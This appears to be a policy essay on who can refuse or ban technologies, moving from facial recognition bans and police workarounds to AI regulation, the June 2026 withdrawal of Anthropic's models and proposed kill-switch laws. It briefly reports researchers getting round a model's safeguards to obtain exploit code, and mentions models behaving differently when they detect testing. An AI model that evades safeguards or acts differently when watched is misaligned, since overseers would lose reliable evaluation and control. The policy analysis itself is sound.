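Axon, a leading maker of police body cameras, asked a board of outside experts for advice on the ethics of its products. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against putting face matching on body cameras because it considered the technology too unreliable. It wanted the technology to become far more accurate, and to work equally well across races and genders, before anyone used it this way. Axon agreed, and Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the technology "raises serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations.

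Nine members of Axon's ethics board, most of the board, resigned in June 2022 over a different product. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company had announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers. It paused the project after the resignations.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face matching on Axon's cameras. Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* puts the watchlist at about 7,000 people and reports that a former chair of the ethics board was among those concerned. According to Malwarebytes, the software ran in the background without alerting officers to matches, and the police and Axon said it deleted images that matched nobody. According to the Municipal Information Network (2025), the police hoped the technology would eventually make officers and the public safer, and planned to review the results before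 any further tests.

Two outside checks on the Edmonton police's facial recognition trial came too late. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner thought the police should have waited for a review. The algorithm's supplier, Corsight AI, became publicly known only after the trial, through Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, so outsiders could not look up the algorithm's test results while officers were using it. The system also failed for a week because of a "critical fault".

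Axon had some reason to reconsider, because the board's advice had been "not yet" and the software had improved. But the board had also asked for equal performance across groups, and NIST's results show that this can't be assumed. Corsight's algorithm should have been tested against that condition, and the results published, before it was tried on the public. Axon could skip this step because the board's role was only advisory.

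In Edmonton, too, some objections would remain even if the system were accurate. A critic named Christian, quoted in Biometric Update's report on the missing approval, points out that police wear body cameras so that the public can hold them to account, and argues that this trial turns the cameras on the public. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

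### Rite Aid and the European Union

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. The company had not tested the system's accuracy and had put poor-quality photographs on its watchlist. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more common in areas with many Black or Asian residents.

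The order required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to stop whenever it could not control the risks to customers. Most organisations have no such stopping rule enforced by a regulator. But the order was based on errors and careless management, so other shops remained free to use the same technology more carefully. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before the five-year ban ended.

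The European Union's AI Act restricts the purpose instead. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, along with some other uses of AI, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

1. Finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack.
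3. Locating or identifying someone suspected of one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The police then need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

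Police in London scan crowds for people on a long and varied watchlist. This practice would be hard to fit into the EU's exceptions, which require police to be looking for specific people. Britain has no law dedicated to facial recognition, according to Malwarebytes. The EU's ban still lets police search recorded footage under looser rules, and it does not apply to shops, which must comply with data protection law.

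The exceptions also require cameras and software to be ready before an emergency. In *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, interviewed by French (2025), warns about surveillance technology in general that "if you build it, it will be used". Requiring a court's permission guards against this only if someone can detect searches the police run without it.

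### The case for police use

The main argument against a ban is that the police would arrest fewer dangerous people. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests the Metropolitan Police made using facial recognition involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Someone whose attacker is still free may care far more about an arrest than about having a camera check their own face. In the Metropolitan Police statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner called the technology one of the biggest breakthroughs for policing.

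Without facial recognition, police still rely on human judgement to identify people. Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. Officers who stop passers-by because they resemble a wanted man also make false matches, and usually nobody counts them. A fair comparison between facial recognition and human judgement would include those stops.

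Arrest figures alone can't show how much the cameras add, because the police would have found some of the people arrested anyway. A six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests, and UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with a year earlier. Nobody can tell how much of that fall the pilot caused without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras. The police could also compare the arrests with what the same officers would have achieved by visiting suspects' homes.

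The number of people scanned also matters. According to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about 3,500 faces for each arrest. Whether people find that ratio acceptable depends on whether they see a scan as a glance from a passing officer or as an identity check without suspicion, and more accurate software would not settle that disagreement.

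### Reversals and workarounds

In July 2021, Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, the legislature replaced the ban with rules that let police use the technology for listed purposes, but not to track people live in public. The algorithm had to score at least 98 percent for "true positives" in a NIST test and vary little in performance between demographic groups.

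This kept much of the protection against surveillance, but the accuracy test is inadequate on its own. It measures the true-positive rate, the share of people in the database whom the software finds, but not how often the software flags someone who isn't in the database. In the example of 100,000 faces, software could find every wanted person and still be wrong in 91 percent of its alerts.

California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. The ban lapsed on 1 January 2023 when legislators did not renew it.

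New Orleans shows how police can get around a ban and how a council can weaken one. In December 2020 the city council banned facial recognition, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches in violent cases, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. The council then considered requiring a judge to approve each request, but dropped the idea because the judges said they needed to understand the technology better first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

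Using the technology for surveillance was still forbidden, but a private nonprofit called Project NOLA was doing it. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) puts the number of its facial recognition cameras at more than 200. For about two years, Project NOLA sent alerts to officers through an app. It had no contract with the police, and its founder decided who went on the watchlist. According to Stanley, the system played a part in dozens of arrests, and the people arrested were not told about it.

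Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after questions about their legality, then asked the council to loosen the rules. The proposed law would have allowed live scanning for missing people and for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Its co-author, council member Eugene Green, cited two recent cases in which the cameras had identified suspects and argued that this made residents safer. Opponents replied that a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agents, so the city could not guarantee its promise to keep the data from those agents.

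The council did not pass the proposal, but the searches continued. Emails that a privacy researcher obtained show that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. When the researcher complained, the police department replied that these requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley presumed the practice was still going on in April 2026 but had no records from after November 2025.

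Police in stricter cities have got round bans more simply, by having other agencies run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, without getting a match. In Austin, Texas, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. Where there is no ban, police can start a trial before a regulator has looked at it, as in Edmonton. Police in Western Australia did the same in June 2026, when they began live scanning from a marked van (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*).

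### Which bans lasted

| Ban | What could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco agencies, 2019 | A vote by the city's legislators | Still in place, though police have asked other forces for searches |
| California police body cameras, 2020 | A fixed date | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Vermont police, 2020 | A vote by the state legislature | Still in place, with an exception from 2021 for child sexual exploitation cases |
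| New York schools, 2020 | An order from the education commissioner | Still in place for facial recognition |
| New Orleans police, 2020 | A vote by the city council | Relaxed in 2022, and officers evaded the remaining limits |
| Virginia local police, 2021 | A vote by the state legislature | Replaced by rules in 2022 |

A ban with no end date is easier to keep than one that expires, since supporters of California's ban needed a new law to extend it. But this doesn't fully explain which bans lasted. The bans in San Francisco, New Orleans and Virginia had no end date, legislators could lift any of them by an ordinary vote, and only San Francisco's survived intact.

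Political demand probably mattered more. New Orleans changed its law when violent crime was rising and the mayor, the police and business groups all wanted the technology. New York's schools had no comparable record of prevented violence to weigh against the ban. Vermont's legislators addressed one of the strongest arguments for using the technology with a narrow exception and kept the rest of the ban.

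The reason for a refusal also seems to affect how long it lasts. Stanley recounts that police in Tampa, Florida, tried live scanning in 2001 and did not identify a single person from their database. That failure discredited the technology for years, but it gave no reason to refuse software that works. Axon's refusal, which also rested largely on accuracy, lasted six years. Legislators who object to surveillance itself should say so in the law, so that better accuracy does not look like a reason to repeal it.

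Six laws are too few to prove any of this, and officers can ignore a ban that is still in force. To prevent that, lawmakers can define "use" to include asking anyone else to run a search, require police to record where each identification came from, and have an outsider check those records. San Francisco's ban already covered information from other agencies, but officers still asked for it. In New Orleans, a newspaper had to investigate and go through thousands of pages of public records to discover what the police were doing.

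## Who can refuse a system, and with what power

Anyone who refuses a system needs both knowledge and power. New Orleans' city council had the legal power to stop live face scanning but could not see what officers were doing. Axon's ethics board knew what the company was planning but could only advise. It also matters whether those refusing are independent of the people who want the system, and what they will lose by saying no.

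| Decision-maker | What they can see | Independence | Does their "no" bind? | What saying no costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project team and employees | Nearly everything about their own project | Low | Only if the organisation gives them a veto | Possibly their job |
| Company boards and trusts | What executives show them | Partial | Yes, inside the company | A fight with executives, staff and investors |
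| Outside evaluators | What the company lets them see | Partial, since they need the company's cooperation | No | Future access or contracts |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | High or low, depending on who can dismiss them | Yes, within their legal powers | Lawsuits, political pressure and blame for lost benefits |
| Courts | The evidence the parties present | High | Yes, on the parties | Little for the judge, a lot for whoever sues |
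| Legislatures | Hearings and published reports | Partial, since companies lobby and donate | Yes, on everyone in their territory | Votes, donations and perhaps an industry |
| People affected | The effects on themselves, rarely the system | High | Rarely | Time, legal fees or the loss of a service |

In general, the people who know a system best have the least power to stop it.

### Employees, boards and evaluators

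Employees can pressure a company to drop a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The protest probably worked because Google did not want to lose engineers who were hard to replace, but the employees had no way to make the company keep its promise.

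California law protects staff of advanced AI developers who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. New York's law originally had similar protections, but legislators removed them in 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither state's law gives employees the power to stop a system from being built or deployed.

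On paper, a board can order a company to stop building or deploying a system. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. Although the dispute was not about whether to build a particular model, a board that cancelled a valuable one could face a similar revolt, and so could Anthropic's trust, which elects most of that company's board.

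Outside evaluators have even less power. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's safety argument was inadequate, but it could not block a model, and its next review depends on a company granting it access. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access and requiring a halt if they report a result specified in the law in advance.

### The people affected

Under EU data protection law, people can refuse to let a machine alone make a significant decision about them, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. Someone who uses this right gets a human decision, but the system stays in use for everyone else.

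German works councils, which employees elect, have a much stronger power. An employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring its staff without the council's agreement, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg held that a works council could not block ChatGPT where staff used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see what they typed.

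This arrangement suits workplaces because the people affected are easy to identify and already have representatives. Benefit claimants and people walking past a camera have neither advantage, which is one reason to let a regulator act for them.

### Bans and regulators' powers in Europe

The broadest statutory refusal of AI now in force is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices:

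1. Manipulating people, for example subliminally, in ways that cause significant harm.
2. Exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm.
3. Scoring people on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment.
4. Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality.
5. Building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
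6. Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting people by their bodies to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions.
8. Live facial recognition by police in public places, with the exceptions described earlier.

The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most of the bans, a regulator only has to prove what the system does, and a developer can't defend the system by showing that it is accurate. The first two bans are harder to enforce because the regulator must also prove that the system has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

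Article 5 does not rule out any general-purpose model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers over these models too. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore refuse a model, but companies don't need its approval before a launch. The act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have little power over a model that a company trains and keeps to itself.

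Data protection authorities can also refuse an AI system. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT, and no check to keep young children out. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The Garante could act quickly because it was enforcing an existing law and did not first have to decide whether chatbots were good for society.

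In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Its owners replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A binding order is much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to consider bans but gives no regulator a new power. Under Article 16(4), each state that joins must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can meet this duty by holding a review and banning nothing. Most impact-assessment rules have the same weakness, because they require an assessment but not any particular outcome.

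### The June 2026 withdrawals

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but in June 2026 its government took two of the world's most capable models offline faster than any European regulator has.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners.

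On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

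The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method made the model identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

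If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the availability of other models made the restriction hard to sustain. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the result. The government had not published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders could not weigh its reasons against the company's.

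On 26 June, Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the government lifted the controls within three weeks, a court may never decide whether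 they were lawful.

The episode shows that the US government can enforce a refusal, at least for a few weeks. But the government had not stated in advance what result would lead to one. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued within days that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent standard for using it.

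### Voluntary access before release

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order to Anthropic made this framework less voluntary in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such government reviews should not become permanent practice.

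Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. No company has to take part, but every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

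Just Security points out that the administration could not have set up an official licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to require companies to get clearance without that authority. An informal system avoids that obstacle because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge in court.

The government also needs people who can judge the models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that the government had not hired the necessary experts and was running an "almost vibes-based system". The complaint may be partisan, since Khan served the other party, but the secrecy makes it hard to rebut.

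### State laws and New York's lost ban

New York came closest to a US law that would keep a dangerous model off the market. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain kinds of misuse or autonomous behaviour.

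Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and the version that became law on 27 March 2026 dropped the ban, as Cooley's analysis confirms. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier text and sets no other limit on risk. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the original duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. The change brought New York's law close to California's, which also relies on disclosure.

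From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating an advanced model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer that files it accurately can go ahead even if its model is extremely dangerous.

New York's law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them if they don't. A company that promises in its framework to halt at some threshold and then carries on would therefore be breaking the law. However, the company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also carry on and pay the fine, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the law covers companies with revenue above $500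 million a year, a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The rule may also discourage companies from making firm promises, since a vague framework is much harder to break.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law gives them 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could establish that a company had ignored its own halt condition, which would make promises to halt more credible. None of the three laws appears to let a state keep a model off the market because it is too dangerous.

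### How medicines regulators refuse

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that the drug is safe and that it works. The company must also submit its plans before it first tests the drug on people, and the FDA then has 30 days to put the trial on hold. If the FDA does nothing in that time, the trial can start.

The FDA often refuses drug applications. In 2014, its researchers reported on 302 applications for entirely new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151 of them, or half, at the first attempt. It later approved another 71, after a median delay of 435 days, which left 80 (26 percent) without approval. Most of these refusals were not final, at least formally, because the company could return with better evidence.

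Newer figures are less complete. In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters for applications made between 2020 and 2024, covering products it had since approved, and then 89 more for products it had not. These letters improve the public record, but they do not give a refusal rate because the FDA did not publish them alongside every application it received. An earlier study by FDA staff found that when the agency asked for a new trial of a drug's safety or effectiveness, companies did not publicly disclose the request about 40 percent of the time. AI companies would also be tempted to leave out such information, so a regulator should publish its own reasons for a refusal.

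### Could AI need approval too?

Approval before use would suit some AI systems better than others. The hospital alert and the benefits tool in the earlier examples resemble drugs in that each has one purpose, a known group of affected people and a measurable target, so a regulator could ask for a trial and set a limit.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices. For most of them, the maker had to show that the device was about as safe and effective as one already on sale. An existing device is a weak comparator, because a hospital might be better off with neither. A regulator for public-sector AI should instead copy the rules for drugs and also require a comparison with a simple rule.

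A general-purpose model is a much harder case because it has no single use to test, and the harms that worry regulators most may be too rare for any trial to measure or may not appear when the model detects that it is being tested. Timing is also a problem, since the FDA aims to finish an ordinary review of a new drug in ten months, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it had shelved the previous version. Approval at launch would also come too late to prevent damage that a model can do inside the company during training, a risk that a drug in storage doesn't pose.

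These differences rule out copying the FDA's procedure, but they don't justify letting companies release any model they like. A licensing law could apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to make a safety case on a few catastrophic risks before the largest stages of training and again before release. The regulator could charge developers for its running costs, as New York will, and use the money to hire people who can judge the safety cases. Unless it refused nearly every model, it would still have to accept arguments weaker than the evidence from a clinical trial.

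Licensing in the United States also raises a question of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing law include protections for speech. If a developer wants to publish a model's weights, approval has to come before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer loses control once the weights are published, so a later refusal would achieve little.

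### The case for leaving it to legislatures

When a risk falls on everyone, there is a strong argument that elected legislators should decide whether to take it. A legislature can also bind every developer in the country, so no company has to fear that it will stop while its domestic rivals carry on. And a legislature can reject a purpose outright, which an evaluator has no authority to do without a rule.

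Two US bills from 2026 would use this power in very different ways. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican sponsored in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the triggers, which include a loss of control over a model and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Unlike the June export order, the bill states what results could lead to an order, though the threshold for deaths and damage would be met only after a disaster.

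The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Companies would also have to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties that include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

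Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Democrats won control in November's elections, but a president who opposes strict regulation could still veto it.

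On 12 November, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) lists the same defendants.

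The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Only someone who has lost money or property can sue under this law, but California's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as such a loss in 2023.

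If the nonprofits won, the order would bind some of the world's leading developers without a vote in Congress. But a judge would be badly placed to manage it, because the court would see only the evidence the two sides chose to present and would have to decide what counts as a new model and what proof of safety would end the freeze. The order also wouldn't stop developers who were not defendants. The suit may do more good by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents, which legislators could then use.

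### Bans that cover too much

The Sanders and Casar bill could be read as banning more than its sponsors intend. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower standard than the name suggests. Current models equal most people at translation, programming and much of mathematics, so a prosecutor could argue that the bill bans some of them. The second part of the definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can test directly.

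A vague ban with prison sentences would probably also stop harmless research, because careful people would avoid anything the ban might cover. Legislators could reduce this problem by having the new department publish specific tests and update them every year. Companies would then train models to score just below the limit, but everyone would know what the limit was.

### Driving development abroad

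RANE warns that US limits on advanced models could slow American companies and hand Chinese rivals a victory. How much this matters depends on where the harm occurs. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work protects European workers whatever employers do elsewhere, and a council that rejects a benefits tool likewise protects its own residents. RANE's objection has little force against such refusals, which cover most of the systems people meet in daily life.

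The objection that a ban in one country doesn't bind others has much more force for models that could cause a catastrophe, because a disaster that starts in one country can reach all the others. A ban in the United States would remove only the risk from American models, and could increase the risk from foreign ones if researchers and investors moved abroad. Sanders and Casar want the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. That is the right remedy, but their bill can only tell US officials to seek it. In the meantime, the United States would have some leverage, since Chinese companies still want American chips.

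### Using a refusal as a weapon

Whoever can refuse a system can also demand something in return for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if companies need government approval to earn revenue, the government could first ask for safety measures and later for control over what models say. It compares this with China, where the government can veto AI products.

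The June withdrawals worried critics. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government then applied export controls to the same disfavoured company without publishing any criteria. The Cato Institute fears that developers will now always have to watch for the next creative use of an old law. Both institutes generally oppose regulation, but Conner, who favours it, shares the concern and imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

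None of this proves that the order was political. The government had a specific report of a security problem, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the problem. But when the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one.

Conner proposes giving the government a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That is better than either the present arrangement or no power at all. An official facing an urgent threat can't wait for a trial, so the order should take effect at once, but it should lapse after a fixed period unless the government publishes its reasons or shows them to a judge. With a two-week limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, four days before Commerce lifted the controls, unless the government had given its reasons.
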